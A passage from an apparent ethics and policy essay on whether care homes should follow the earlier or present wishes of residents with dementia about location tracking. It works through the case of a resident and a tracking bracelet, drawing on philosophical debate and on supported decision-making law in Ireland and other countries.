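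Carers therefore need to know why someone refused. Bae (2018) proposes reading a directive as conditional on its reasons in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*. If Margo refused treatment because she expected dementia to take away her self-awareness and her ability to plan, her carers should check whether it has, without judging whether her reasons were good. A woman who refused cameras because she did not want strangers to see her undressed might have accepted radar, which forms no image. If she refused because she thought nobody had any business knowing when she got out of bed, radar would be just as bad.

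### A tracker the person pulls off

A man who dreads getting lost might ask for a tracker but later pull it off. The nearest parallel in the literature concerns medical research. Buller (2014), in *Advance Directives, Critical Interests, and Dementia Research*, describes William, a fictional 77-year-old with moderate to severe dementia. While competent, he said repeatedly that he wanted to join clinical trials, even ones involving hardship and risk. According to the summary in *Dementia research and advance consent* (2015), a reply to Buller, the argument is that taking part in research can be a critical interest that lasts through dementia and takes precedence over the burden the person feels during the trial.

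William wanted his illness to help other people, which is a conviction about what would make his life good. A wish for a tracker is usually more practical. The man may have wanted to avoid the terror of being lost, which is an experiential interest, and he may now find the tracker more frightening than getting lost. But he may also have wanted to spare his daughter nights of searching for him, which could be a critical interest.

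Another difficulty is that the right Cantor defends, which he bases on self-determination and bodily integrity, is mainly a right to refuse. When doctors withhold Lee's antibiotic, they leave her body alone, as she asked. When staff force a bracelet onto a man who once asked for it, his earlier decision supports them, but his bodily integrity counts against them. The argument from medical treatment therefore applies more easily to a directive that refuses monitoring, because carers can obey it by doing nothing.

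Staff may also have to struggle with the person to fasten a tracker every morning for years, whereas withholding an antibiotic from Lee would take one decision, and she would not live long with the result. Dworkin himself noted that opposing people with dementia can agitate them so much that it does more harm than good. A strong enough conviction might justify causing that distress once, but it is much harder to justify causing it several hundred times.

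Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, compares refusing devices with refusing food, medication or a shower, and argues that carers should normally accept the refusal in both cases. Pressure is harder to justify for devices because they are usually useful but not essential to survival, health or hygiene. Nordgren allows that carers might be justified in deceiving or even coercing someone who falls very often into having a fall detector. But Nordgren doubts that they could justify hiding a GPS tracker on someone or forcing them to wear one, since a carer or relative could accompany the person on walks.

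An explicit earlier agreement also matters more for devices than for washing. A man who showered every day for 70 years has left good evidence that he wanted to be clean, but hardly anyone has a similar history of wearing a tracker.

Nordgren cites the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which holds that neither past nor present wishes should automatically come first. The Council says carers should consider how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it causes. This approach gives earlier wishes less authority than Dworkin does, and it suits a daily intrusion such as monitoring better, because the person's distress can grow while the decision stays the same.

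### What follows for Mr Jenkins

If Mr Jenkins refused tracking in writing and now enjoys the bracelet, the home should take it off. This assumes that he has lost the overall competence Dworkin describes, that his refusal covered this kind of device, and that his reasons still apply. The staff would accept some danger because he accepted it, much as the English deputy manager did for the resident who refused a pressure mat. They could give him an ordinary watch instead, since he likes having one.

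If he agreed to tracking and now fights the bracelet, his resistance does not cancel the agreement, again provided that he can no longer competently decide about it. The staff may keep tracking him, and moving the bracelet to his ankle looks better than it did in the published case because it would carry out something he had asked for. The conclusion is less firm here, though, because he told his daughter that he would want staff to know where he was, which a tag he does not feel would achieve, but he did not ask anyone to hold his arm down. If he had foreseen the struggle and told her to insist, she would have a stronger case, but the staff would still have to consider his distress and should stop if the struggle made his days miserable.

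## The case for following the person's present wishes

Most of Dworkin's critics think carers should listen to the man who clasps his hands together, whatever he agreed to before he fell ill. They disagree about why. Some of their reasons apply only to residents who still have values of their own, while others apply to anyone who can push a hand away.

### What people know when they write a directive

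The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that people who write directives about dementia have never lived with it. Carter reports Dresser's point that Margo could not have known before her illness what dementia would be like, or what treatment would be available by then. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death while the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. In *Advance Care Planning*, she also warns of possible discrimination against the "later self".

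People who decide about monitoring in advance cannot fully test what they are deciding about. A woman can wear a tracker for a week while she is well and learn whether the strap itches, but she cannot find out what it is like to wear one without knowing why it is there.

Carers who set a directive aside need another basis for their decisions. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, discusses a standard for patients who left no clear instructions, based on the benefits and burdens of each option for the patient now. By this standard, a family could not refuse antibiotic tablets for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities. Refusing chemotherapy for someone with moderate dementia is much harder to judge, because the patient may not understand or remember the reason for the discomfort. A resident who forgets why he is wearing a wrist strap is in a similar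 position, since he feels the strap but gets no reassurance from it.

The result depends on what counts as a burden. Under the narrower definition that Dresser describes, lost privacy or dignity counts only if the patient consciously experiences the loss. This protects a contented woman from relatives who find her life undignified, but not from a bedroom camera she never notices. A broader definition also includes what a reasonable person would mind. That could justify removing the camera, but only by letting healthy people decide what should matter to her.

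Poor information does not usually justify overriding someone's decision. Doctors respect a competent patient's refusal of an operation she has never had. Vogelstein, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects that putting a patient's welfare above her directive is ordinary paternalism unless something explains why dementia is an exception. Dresser's defenders can answer that a competent patient who has misjudged her future can change her mind when she finds out. A patient with dementia may no longer be able to compare what she expected when she wrote her directive with how her life turned out, so someone else has to make the comparison.

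People may wrongly predict what living with dementia will be like for them. That is a good reason to check a directive against the life the person actually leads, but not a reason to set aside a directive whose author predicted correctly. A woman who nursed her mother through dementia, saw her become contented and still wrote a directive refusing treatment for herself has not obviously made a mistake.

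### Whether the directive comes from someone else

Dresser raised a more radical possibility in 1986. On one influential theory, people survive over time only through psychological continuity, meaning connections such as memory and personality. If dementia breaks enough of these connections, the old individual has ceased to exist and a new one lives in the same body, as Jaworska explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Any agreement in Mr Jenkins's file would then have been made by someone else and would not bind him.

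The usual reply is that someone whose personality changes is still the same person. Relatives who say that a man is no longer himself are describing something terrible that has happened to him, so they must think he still exists. If the theory were literally true, Mr Jenkins's daughter would also be a stranger to him, with no family claim to speak for him. The philosopher David DeGrazia points out that losing the abilities of a person ends someone's existence only if human beings are essentially persons. If they are essentially conscious minds of some simpler kind, they can lose those abilities and survive.

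Even if the theory that dementia can create a new individual is right, it applies to few people. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, notes that someone can lose a value while keeping so much memory and personality that it would be hard to deny they are the same person. If the illness has gone far enough to create a new individual, that individual may no longer have the abilities of a person. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think the earlier person then has "something like a property right" over the successor, much as people have a say over their own corpses. But the successor, unlike a corpse, can be frightened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls extending this right to conscious beings controversial.

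McMahan agrees that weak psychological connections matter, but he doesn't claim that anyone has been replaced. People have a special concern for their own past and future, which he calls prudential concern, and he thinks it should weaken as these connections do. In severe dementia, the earlier and later selves would then have little stake in each other. McMahan still sides with the earlier self, even though this seems to free the later one from the directive. He imagines a woman devoted to creative intellectual work who, in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, thinks living on with dementia would be horribly degrading. He argues that her early wishes should prevail because they belong to a "higher self" and to the longer, more unified part of her life. He also thinks that a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in living on.

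Ott (2009) argues in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that McMahan's position is inconsistent, because connections too weak to support concern are also too weak to support authority. Jaworska disputes McMahan's view of the patient's interests. Like Byers, she doubts that dementia can do much damage to the life before it, so she thinks a present interest in survival is more vital than an earlier interest in a well-shaped life.

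Her approach of comparing what each self has at stake suits monitoring better than McMahan's ranking of selves. If Mr Jenkins agreed to a tracker only to save the staff some trouble, that interest is small compared with his present interest in avoiding a struggle every morning.

Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, supports a general policy of enforcing advance directives on normative grounds rather than on a metaphysical account of what makes a person the same over time. Where a directive is vague, though, Barzun lets the patient's proxy consider what the patient's character with dementia adds to the patient's life as a whole.

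### Valuing and wanting

Jaworska's better-known argument does not depend on any of this. She thinks Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold a conviction with the ability to act on it, and that dementia can separate the two. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may firmly believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks the conviction is enough to give the woman's present outlook authority, and that her surrogate should help her act on that conviction.

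Valuing something is more than wanting it. According to Carter, Jaworska identifies three marks of a value: people think they are right to hold it, it affects their sense of their own worth, and it matters to them apart from how it feels to fulfil it. A man who wants a cup of tea and doesn't get one is merely disappointed. But if he thinks a grown man should not have to account for his movements, being followed may humiliate him, and he could object to a tracking tag he cannot feel. Hirsch (2023) similarly argues that some people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease have "pre-forms" of autonomy, which express what is important to them and are more than desires.

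Jaworska's view can also favour letting a person die. She describes Mr O'Connor, whose religion had made refusing life-saving treatment unthinkable. He lost most of his beliefs to Alzheimer's disease, and after his wife died he said he was ready to die. If that statement expresses what he now values, it counts as much as another patient's wish to live.

In later work Jaworska lowered her threshold from valuing to caring, a lasting emotional attachment that need not involve any judgment about what is good. Franklin-Hall raises the best objection to this view, using the example of Ms Bell, who always meant to keep her heirlooms in the family. At 85, with fairly advanced dementia, she happily gives them away to neighbours and friends. She still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's view her old wish has no bearing on her interests. If she no longer cares about anything by 88, the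 old wish counts again. It is strange for an interest to lapse and return because of changes in her attitude to other things.

Franklin-Hall thinks carers should ask whether she can still understand and appreciate why the heirlooms mattered to her. If she can, she has revised her view; otherwise she has only lost her old value, in Jongsma's sense, and that value still counts.

This is a strong reason not to disregard past values in favour of present ones, but it does not show that present values lack authority. Franklin-Hall agrees that Ms Bell's concern for her neighbours also shapes her interests. When her past and present values conflict, he suggests imagining that Ms Bell as she was before the illness is watching her present self with sympathy and is about to take her place, and asking what that earlier self would want. He adds that serving a past value may not be worth it if it causes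 significant harm.

### Control without full reasoning

A person with dementia who cannot explain what he values can still refuse a spoonful of soup. Seana Shiffrin argued in a 2004 reply to Dworkin that such choices deserve protection too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shiffrin holds that a central point of autonomy is that people control their experiences by making choices and carrying them out. *Advance decisions in dementia*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, also defends some right to make present choices, because of the "sense of liberty" this gives.

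When Mr Jenkins turns away from the bracelet, he may be making one of the few decisions he can still carry out alone in a locked building. Staff who fasten it anyway take that decision away from him, even if he has forgotten the bracelet an hour later. Shiffrin's argument is weaker against a radar unit on the ceiling, because staff can use it without overruling anything he does.

Dworkin's defenders can grant that control matters but insist that choices expressing values matter much more. But a more important kind of interest does not always outweigh a less important one. Franklin-Hall, citing Shiffrin, says that the smallest gain for someone's convictions cannot matter more than avoiding intense and prolonged pain. Dworkin's defenders can also argue that toddlers have wills too, and that parents rightly overrule them. However, a parent who holds a child back from the road is protecting someone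 who will later run her own life, whereas overruling a man with advancing dementia brings him no such freedom later.

Control is therefore a reason to stop monitoring, especially in everyday care, but a serious danger can outweigh it. Shelton argues that advance directives should apply less to feeding people with dementia than many have assumed, and Nordgren's comparison between refusing food and refusing a device suggests the same for a monitoring bracelet.

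### Wishes that have disappeared

Vogelstein argues against the directive but does not give present wishes any special status. In his view, autonomy means living as one wants, so respecting it requires carers to honour only desires the person currently and competently holds.

In Vogelstein's main example, a man called Jim orders a blue car on Monday because blue stands for all that is good and holy to him. On Tuesday an illness permanently destroys his colour vision and everything he knows about colour. When the dealer rings to confirm the paint, Jim is incapacitated, so his wife has to answer for him. Jim no longer has any desire that a blue car would satisfy or frustrate, so Vogelstein thinks she would not violate his autonomy by choosing another colour. He reasons the same way about a happy woman with severe dementia who has lost every trace of the values behind her directive. In his view,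 autonomy gives her doctors no reason to follow the directive or to override it, so they should decide on the basis of her welfare.

This also explains why Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers. He never lost his desire to avoid it, just as people do not lose their desires when they sleep.

Unlike the woman, Jim left no instructions. If he had foreseen his illness and insisted on blue regardless, more people might feel that his wife should order it. Vogelstein replies that whether a lost desire counts cannot depend on what the person desired, and that people who want their own directives followed are biased.

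The reply is less convincing than the example, because a person who writes a directive is also trying to commit other people. Vogelstein suggests that society may have to honour wills because it has promised to. A care home that accepted a resident's written refusal of cameras when they moved in has arguably made a promise too. Vogelstein can allow for this, since he thinks respect for persons may give former desires some weight, though not enough to override the person's welfare.

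Following only present attitudes can also let staff do too little. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, a care home lets Mr Amato walk about half-dressed and gives him little privacy in his room, because he does not seem to mind. His children know that he once thought propriety and privacy essential to living with dignity. If he has really lost that concern, Vogelstein's argument leaves only a weak objection to putting a camera in his room.

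Carter asks instead whether a wish is authentic, meaning that the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. This test is adapted from a theory by the philosopher John Christman. Someone who can no longer reflect can still have authentic wishes, because a carer can reflect for them, using their settled behaviour as evidence. An alcoholic's craving may fail the test because he would reject it once it subsided. Margo's contentment passes the test because she shows it every day and will not recover from her dementia.

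Carter would have carers follow the parts of a directive that still apply. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation partly because she dreaded dementia and partly because the procedure would probably injure her without reviving her. Carers can disregard the dread, which she no longer feels, and still withhold resuscitation to spare her the injury.

Margo might be dismayed by her life if she could reflect on it. Carter replies that she will never regain that ability and shows no sign of such worries, so carers need not consider them. This seems too quick, because Carter's test asks what Margo would reject on reflection, but the reply excludes much of what reflection might change. Franklin-Hall relies on her earlier self's reflection instead, though he admits that this may seem to favour the past. Carter's test is more reliable for the narrower task of distinguishing a settled dislike from a passing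 mood.

### Why Mr Jenkins pulls off the bracelet

Suppose the staff at Sunny Meadows want to know why Mr Jenkins keeps taking off the bracelet. It may be uncomfortable, he may misunderstand what it is, or he may object to what it does. They can learn a lot by changing one thing at a time.

The strap is the easiest thing to check first. The staff found no sore skin, but a strap can pinch without leaving a mark. If he happily wears a softer one on the same wrist, the old strap was probably the problem. Moving the bracelet to his ankle was a poor test because it both changed how the bracelet felt and hid it from him.

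The staff should also ask him what he thinks the bracelet is, at a time of day when he talks most easily. He may believe that it is another man's watch, or a hospital band that means he has to go back. If a short explanation settles him for the day, his refusal was probably based on a mistaken belief like these. If he forgets the explanation within minutes and pulls the bracelet off again, the refusal is still weak evidence of his values, but he becomes alarmed again each time.

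Notes kept over a couple of weeks would show whether he resists every day or only when he is tired, in pain or with a particular member of staff. Resistance that comes and goes with a urinary infection is a passing state in Carter's sense. If he still resists when he is rested and cheerful, the resistance is more likely to be settled. Even then, it is not necessarily a value, because he may just dislike having anything on his wrist.

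To find out whether he objects to being tracked, the staff have to take the bracelet away and see whether he still objects. They could say they would like to know where he is and offer him someone to walk with. If he gladly accepts the company, he probably does not mind people knowing where he is. If he waves the companion away, says he is not a child and looks ashamed as well as annoyed, he is showing the signs Jaworska looks for. Someone who lacks the words to give a reason can show much the same by resisting every form of supervision while accepting other kinds of help.

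The explanations can overlap. If he thinks the bracelet is a prisoner's tag, he is mistaken, but he may be right that other people are using it to keep track of him. Explaining that he is not a prisoner would correct the mistake without answering his objection to being tracked. If the staff still cannot tell why he objects, they know that wearing the bracelet distresses him, which is a reason to look for an alternative.

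### Verdicts on the mixed cases

The arguments often recommend the same thing for Mr Jenkins, but on different conditions and at different stages of the illness.

| Argument | Agreed then, resists now | Refused then, accepts now | Where it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor information** | Remove the bracelet if it burdens him more than it protects him. | Leave it on if it benefits him and he refused because he misjudged his future. | When he can no longer experience benefits or burdens. At any stage, it is weak against a well-informed directive. |
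| **A different person** | Ignore the agreement, because someone else made it. | Ignore the refusal for the same reason. | It does not apply in mild or moderate dementia. If Buchanan and Brock are right, it stops again when he loses the abilities of a person. |
| **Capacity to value** | Remove it if his resistance expresses a value. | Leave it on if wearing it fits what he values now. | Usually after the moderate stage, or later if caring is enough. |
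| **Control** | Remove it unless the danger is serious. | Leave it on, because he chooses to wear it. | Very late, when he can no longer make and carry out choices. |
| **Lost desires** | If he has lost the desire behind the agreement, decide by his welfare. | If he has lost the desire behind the refusal, decide by his welfare. | It mainly concerns severe dementia. The directive keeps its authority while he still has the desire, as he may in moderate or fluctuating dementia. |
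| **Authenticity** | Remove it if his resistance is settled and he would not disown it. | Leave it on if his acceptance is settled and his old reasons no longer move him. | When his behaviour no longer shows any settled preference. Without evidence of change, the directive stands. |

Mr Jenkins has moderate dementia, so the identity argument does not help him, and Vogelstein's probably does not either. If he agreed to tracking and now resists, the best case for removing the bracelet rests on his distress, his control over his own body, and what he values. That case is strong if he objects to being tracked. If he objects only to the strap, the staff should change it, and they may keep tracking him if he accepts the new one.

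If a man once refused tracking but now likes the "new watch" that tracks him, most of these arguments support letting him keep it. But the staff should check that he knows what it does. If he would be upset to learn that it shows them where he is, his present wishes are against it too.

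## The case for supported decision-making

Supported decision-making covers any arrangement that helps people make and express their own decisions instead of having someone decide for them. Nobody at Sunny Meadows tried to help Mr Jenkins decide about the bracelet. An administrator asked his daughter, staff told him it was for his safety, and when he refused they put it where he would notice it less. Advocates of supported decision-making would say that the home went wrong before anyone had to choose between his past and present wishes. In their view, the staff should have helped him understand the bracelet and say what he thought of it, and then acted on his answer.

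### Legal capacity for everyone

The main legal basis for supported decision-making is Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained its reading of the article in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*.

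Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing treatment. Mental capacity is people's skill at making decisions, which varies from person to person and with their surroundings. The tests used in Ontario and in England and Wales connect the two, because people who cannot understand the information relevant to a decision lose the legal power to make it.

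The Committee wants governments to break this connection. It argues that capacity tests discriminate because assessors apply them to disabled people, and that it is wrong to assume the tests can measure how a person's mind works. A healthy woman of 40 can let a phone app track her everywhere without reading its terms or proving that she understands them, but Mr Jenkins might have to pass a capacity test before he could refuse a wristband.

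The charge of discrimination is strongest when a care home questions a resident's capacity only after he says no. It is weaker against any questioning of what a resident understands, because recognising someone's legal capacity does not mean that they understood a danger they walked into.

The Committee also rejects the best-interests standard for adults. It says others should act on the person's will and preferences, or on the "best interpretation" of them if significant efforts fail to establish what they are. Someone judging Mr Jenkins's best interests asks what would be good for him, whereas someone interpreting his will asks what he would tell them to do. The answers may differ for a man who has always hated people checking on him. The Committee says that protection must respect the right to take risks and make mistakes, so some danger to him would not justify overriding his will.

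Taken literally, the general comment would give his daughter's consent no force. The Committee says that governments must abolish substitute decision-making, in which a surrogate decides, and that offering support alongside it is not enough. It also says that surrogates often gain access to a wide range of personal information, which may violate the person's privacy. Location tags make this concern more pressing because, as Liougas and colleagues note, surrogates often want to see the data, and this is an important reason they agree to the tags.

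The general comment interprets the treaty but does not itself bind governments, and many still allow surrogates to decide. Ireland told the UN in August 2026 that it would keep substitute decision-making for cases where it is "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). It will also maintain its reservation, a formal limit on its acceptance of the treaty.

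### Relational autonomy

Supported decision-making also has a philosophical basis in relational autonomy, the view that people depend on one another and that their relationships can both enable and constrain their choices. If autonomy instead means reaching decisions alone, people become less autonomous as they need more help. Davidson (2019), in *Exploring Relational (and Remaining) Autonomy for People with Dementia*, objects to this definition because people with long-term illnesses often share decisions with their families and health professionals.

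On this view, Mr Jenkins can need help with a decision and still be the one who makes it. He talks most easily among his plants, so a nurse who brings the bracelet to him there to discuss it makes him more able to choose. If the nurse only repeats that the bracelet is for his safety, he has no options to choose between.

Liougas and colleagues add the idea of epistemic injustice, which means giving people's testimony less credibility than it deserves. They argue that carers too often attribute a refusal to dementia or a badly designed device, when it may be a valid choice. In a follow-up article, Liougas and Grigorovich write that homes should stop treating resistance as "noise in the data".

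Relational autonomy explains why help matters, but it does not settle disagreements within a relationship. Mr Jenkins's daughter could say that she is part of his life too, and that her worry should count. The idea can become an argument for family control unless someone specifies whose will the help is meant to serve.

### The bracelet under Irish law

Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* sets out supported decision-making in the most detail. It took effect in April 2023 and replaced wardship, under which a court took charge of an adult's affairs. The Act has three tiers of help, and a person can be on different tiers for different decisions.

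Irish law keeps a capacity test, which the general comment opposes. But the law presumes capacity and requires all practicable steps to help a person decide before anyone concludes that they cannot. An unwise decision does not prove incapacity. The guiding principles in the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the Act allow intervention only where necessary. Anyone who intervenes must restrict the person's rights and freedom as little as possible and have due regard to their privacy and bodily integrity.

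Interveners under Irish law must also give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's "past and present will and preferences". This duty is stronger than the one in England and Wales, where anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity only has to consider the person's past and present wishes. But Irish law does not rank past and present wishes, and interveners must also act for the person's benefit. Their own idea of what is good for the person may therefore still influence the decision.

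#### With a decision-making assistant

Suppose Sunny Meadows is in Ireland and Mr Jenkins can decide about the bracelet if someone explains it well. He can appoint his daughter or a friend as his **decision-making assistant** in a written agreement, which he can revoke at any time. The home's owner and employees cannot be appointed unless they are his close relatives. The assistant gathers and explains information, works out what he wants, helps him say it and tries to get his decision carried out. Under the 2015 Act, the assistant may not decide for him, and the decision is legally his own.

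A good assistant would start by asking the home what the bracelet adds. Liougas and colleagues report that, in the published case, nobody told the resident's daughter how it differed from the hallway cameras. The bracelet would also track him in his bedroom and bathroom, but it could not locate him if he left the building. She could explain this to him a little at a time, with the bracelet in front of them. If he understood and refused, the home would have to leave it off, even if she thought he was being foolish.

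#### With a co-decision-maker

If he can decide only with more help, he can appoint a **co-decision-maker**, who must be a relative or friend he has come to trust. They sign an agreement before two witnesses, and it takes effect once the Decision Support Service, the public body that oversees these arrangements, registers it. A doctor or other health professional must confirm that he can enter the agreement and, with this help, make the decisions it covers.

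He and his co-decision-maker then decide jointly, but the co-decision-maker must go along with his wishes unless doing so would foreseeably cause serious harm to him or someone else. If his daughter held this role, she could not insist on the bracelet just to save staff the time they waste looking for him. But she might have grounds to resist his refusal if he had twice collapsed on the balcony and nobody had found him for hours.

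Even then, she could not consent to the bracelet on her own. A decision covered by the agreement is void unless they make it jointly, so if they could not agree, there would seem to be no valid decision for him to wear it. If she thought he could no longer decide even with her help, she would have to tell the Service.

#### With a decision-making representative

If a court finds that he cannot decide even with a co-decision-maker, it can make the decision itself or appoint a **decision-making representative**. The applicant has to explain why less intrusive measures have failed or are unavailable. The court must limit the scope and duration of the representative's powers to what the situation requires, and under the Act the representative can make only the decisions that the order names. So an order that covers only his medication would not let his daughter consent to location tracking.

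If the order did cover tracking, she would have to find out, as far as possible, what he wants and then decide on his behalf. She would be a surrogate, but with a duty to give effect to his wishes. The order could not conflict with an advance healthcare directive, which matters if his written refusal of tracking qualifies as one. Her consent would not settle whether staff may hold his arm while they fasten the strap.

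A court may appoint a representative because nobody suitable is available as co-decision-maker, even though the person could have decided with one. The *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2022* then requires the representative to decide jointly with the person as far as practicable. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that Ireland's highest court found the High Court had misapplied the principles when it appointed a representative for a young woman. The application will have a new hearing.

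### Laws in other countries

Texas passed the first American law on supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and more than a dozen other states have followed. A supporter in Texas may explain options, collect information and communicate the person's decision, but may not make it. The agreements are for disabled adults who do not meet the legal test for guardianship. They suit someone with mild dementia, but that person may stop qualifying as the illness progresses.

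Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, in force since November 2025, presumes that people receiving aged care can make their own decisions and lets them register supporters. A registered supporter can receive information and help the person decide, but the role gives no power to decide for them. If Mr Jenkins lived in Australia, his daughter could not agree to the bracelet merely because she was his registered supporter.

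Spain's Law 8/2021 abolished guardianship for adults. A court can appoint a curator, who normally assists the person and represents them only in exceptional cases. A curator who represents someone must try to make the decision that person would have made, based on their life history, beliefs and values. In late dementia, this comes close to following the person's earlier wishes. Spanish courts can also impose support on people who reject it, as the Supreme Court did in 2021 with a man who hoarded rubbish at home.

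Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 ended the court orders that had stripped disabled adults of legal capacity. Under the law, what a person says later normally prevails over their advance directive, but they can include a clause of "perennial will", which cancels in advance any later statement that contradicts the directive. A Colombian who feared they would later resist wearing a tracker could try to settle the matter with this clause, but they would still be just as distressed if they later pulled the tracker off.

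### Continuous consent

A care home can ask residents for consent more often without waiting for a new statute. Liougas and colleagues propose continuous consent, in which the home keeps checking that the resident agrees instead of relying on a form that a surrogate signs once. For Mr Jenkins, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The home tells him and his daughter what the bracelet can do for him now, what it might do later and what harm it could cause.
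2. Even if he cannot legally consent, staff ask what he wants and return to the question from time to time.
3. If he objects in words or behaviour, they try to find out why and deal with the cause. Agitation, or repeated attempts to take the bracelet off, leads them to reconsider the consent with him and his daughter.
4. If he keeps objecting, they leave the bracelet off.

The last step gives a resident without capacity something close to a veto. Liougas and colleagues justify it partly by pointing out that a home can provide care without location tags. They also think the bracelet offered Mr Jenkins little or no immediate benefit, partly because the algorithms that might predict decline did not exist yet. The veto would be harder to defend for a device that had already protected a resident from serious harm.

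The proposal also leaves staff to judge when an objection has become persistent. If they stop after one refusal, a bad morning could end monitoring that he would accept later that day, but if they keep trying until he has refused twenty times, they may wear him down. A home could reduce this problem by setting a limit in advance, such as refusals on three separate days after staff have tried a different strap, and by leaving the bracelet off between attempts.

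Continuous consent works least well for sensors that nobody notices. A resident cannot tug at a radar unit on the ceiling, so staff would have to point it out and explain it. They would need time to do this, and better training than the hour provided at Sunny Meadows. Liougas and Grigorovich recommend training staff to respond to refusals, and pausing a system if its benefits remain hypothetical while its burdens are immediate.

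### When will and preferences conflict

The phrase "will and preferences" may refer to two different things. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that a person's will consists of deeply held and fairly stable commitments, while preferences are what the person wants at the moment. When the two conflict, he gives priority to the will. On this reading, a man who always wanted his family to be able to find him might have a will to wear the bracelet and a preference for taking it off. Choosing between them raises the same question that divides Dworkin and his critics.

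The general comment does not fully resolve the conflict between what Mr Jenkins once agreed to and his refusal today. The Committee supports advance planning and says people's instructions should apply when they may be unable to communicate their wishes. But Mr Jenkins can communicate by shaking his head and clasping his hands, and the Committee says states should recognise non-verbal ways of expressing will and preferences. This suggests that his present refusal should count for more than his earlier agreement.

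But the Committee also says that a person who writes a directive should decide when it takes effect and when it ends, without any assessment of mental capacity. He could therefore have written that staff should track him from the day he moved into a care home, even if he objected. Following that instruction would respect his right to plan ahead but conflict with the Committee's demand that others respect his autonomy at all times, including in a crisis.

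Support can sometimes remove the conflict. A man's daughter might remind him that he once asked her to make sure staff could find him, and he might agree to carry a tag in his pocket. If he still refuses everything, somebody has to decide whether to follow his earlier request or his present refusal, and that choice is no easier if the person making it is called a supporter.

### Supporters who steer

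A supporter decides what to explain, in what order and at what time of day. Mr Jenkins's daughter was enthusiastic about the bracelet from the start. As his assistant, she could describe how quickly staff would reach him after a fall and never mention the bathroom. Relatives often put safety first, and research cited by Liougas and colleagues suggests that some are willing to force a person with dementia to use such devices.

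The Committee requires safeguards against undue influence, whose signs are fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. The staff member who moved the bracelet to his ankle so that he would notice it less meant to be kind, but this comes close to manipulation. A daughter who sincerely believes in the bracelet and explains only its advantages might show none of these signs.

Irish law has safeguards against the cruder kinds of pressure. Anyone can complain to the Director of the Decision Support Service about an assistant who exceeds the role. Under the *Amendment Act*, using fraud, coercion or undue influence to force someone to make an assistance agreement is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers a care home that makes a person's place depend on signing such an agreement.

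Subtler steering is harder to detect, partly because the law treats a supported decision as the person's own. When a surrogate consents to a tracker, everyone knows who made the decision and whom to challenge, but the record may not show an assistant's influence if the assistant reports that Mr Jenkins has agreed. An independent advocate could check by asking him again without his daughter in the room. Ireland's publicly funded advocates are already busy. The National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a 10% rise in people seeking help in one year.

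### When support becomes substitution

In late dementia, a person may be unable to follow an explanation or show a consistent preference. The Committee insists that people with high support needs are still entitled to support, and that others should interpret what they want. But an interpreter who infers from a man's love of walking that he would refuse a tracker is making the decision for him, much as a surrogate would. Interpreting his wishes may still lead to a better decision than judging safety alone, because the interpreter has to look for evidence about him.

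Irish figures suggest that surrogates remain common under a law meant to encourage support. The Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* reports over 7,000 arrangements registered since April 2023. More than 5,000 were enduring powers of attorney, in which people name someone to act for them if they later lose capacity, and over 2,000 were orders appointing representatives, so co-decision-making agreements must make up a small share of the total.

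The total understates the support people receive, because it leaves out informal help and may leave out many assistance agreements, which can take effect without registration. Some representatives also replaced wardship, which had given people less say. By the end of 2025 the National Advocacy Service had helped 49 wards through the process of leaving wardship. The government's figures cover people with intellectual disabilities, brain injuries and mental health difficulties as well as dementia, so they do not show how often people with dementia use each tier.

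There is even less evidence about results. The independent report that the Irish minister welcomed assessed the office of the Director of the Decision Support Service and its legal functions, and found the Director effective. It did not assess whether people's decisions came closer to what they wanted. A wider review of the Act, due by April 2028, is meant to focus on the experience of the people who use it.

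An early pilot in Massachusetts followed only nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities and had no comparison group. Those adults could build skills with practice, whereas a person with dementia will usually need more help each year. The Let's Talk Tech pilot is more relevant to monitoring, but it did not show that carers follow people's recorded choices years later.

### The mixed cases with support

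If Mr Jenkins agreed to tracking and now fights the bracelet, his supporters should remind him of his reasons and offer him other ways to let staff find him. If he accepts one, he has made the decision himself. If he keeps refusing, both the general comment and continuous consent favour removing the bracelet, unless he left an instruction to override him. Under Irish law, his refusal settles the matter if he has the capacity to make it with an assistant's help. A co-decision-maker could resist it only to prevent serious harm, and a representative would have to weigh it against his earlier agreement.

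A care home resident with dementia may have refused tracking in writing but now enjoy wearing a tracker he knows as his "new watch". Supporting his decision starts with telling him what the watch does. His daughter could show him his position on the screen and read him what he wrote. If he understands and still wants to wear it, he has changed his mind, and the home should respect that.

If he cannot understand it, all anyone knows is that he likes wearing a watch. His written refusal is then the best evidence of what he thinks about tracking, so the best interpretation of his will is probably that he should have an ordinary watch. Those who defend following earlier wishes would also give him an ordinary watch, but they would not require anyone to ask him first.

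## Does monitoring prevent falls and injuries?

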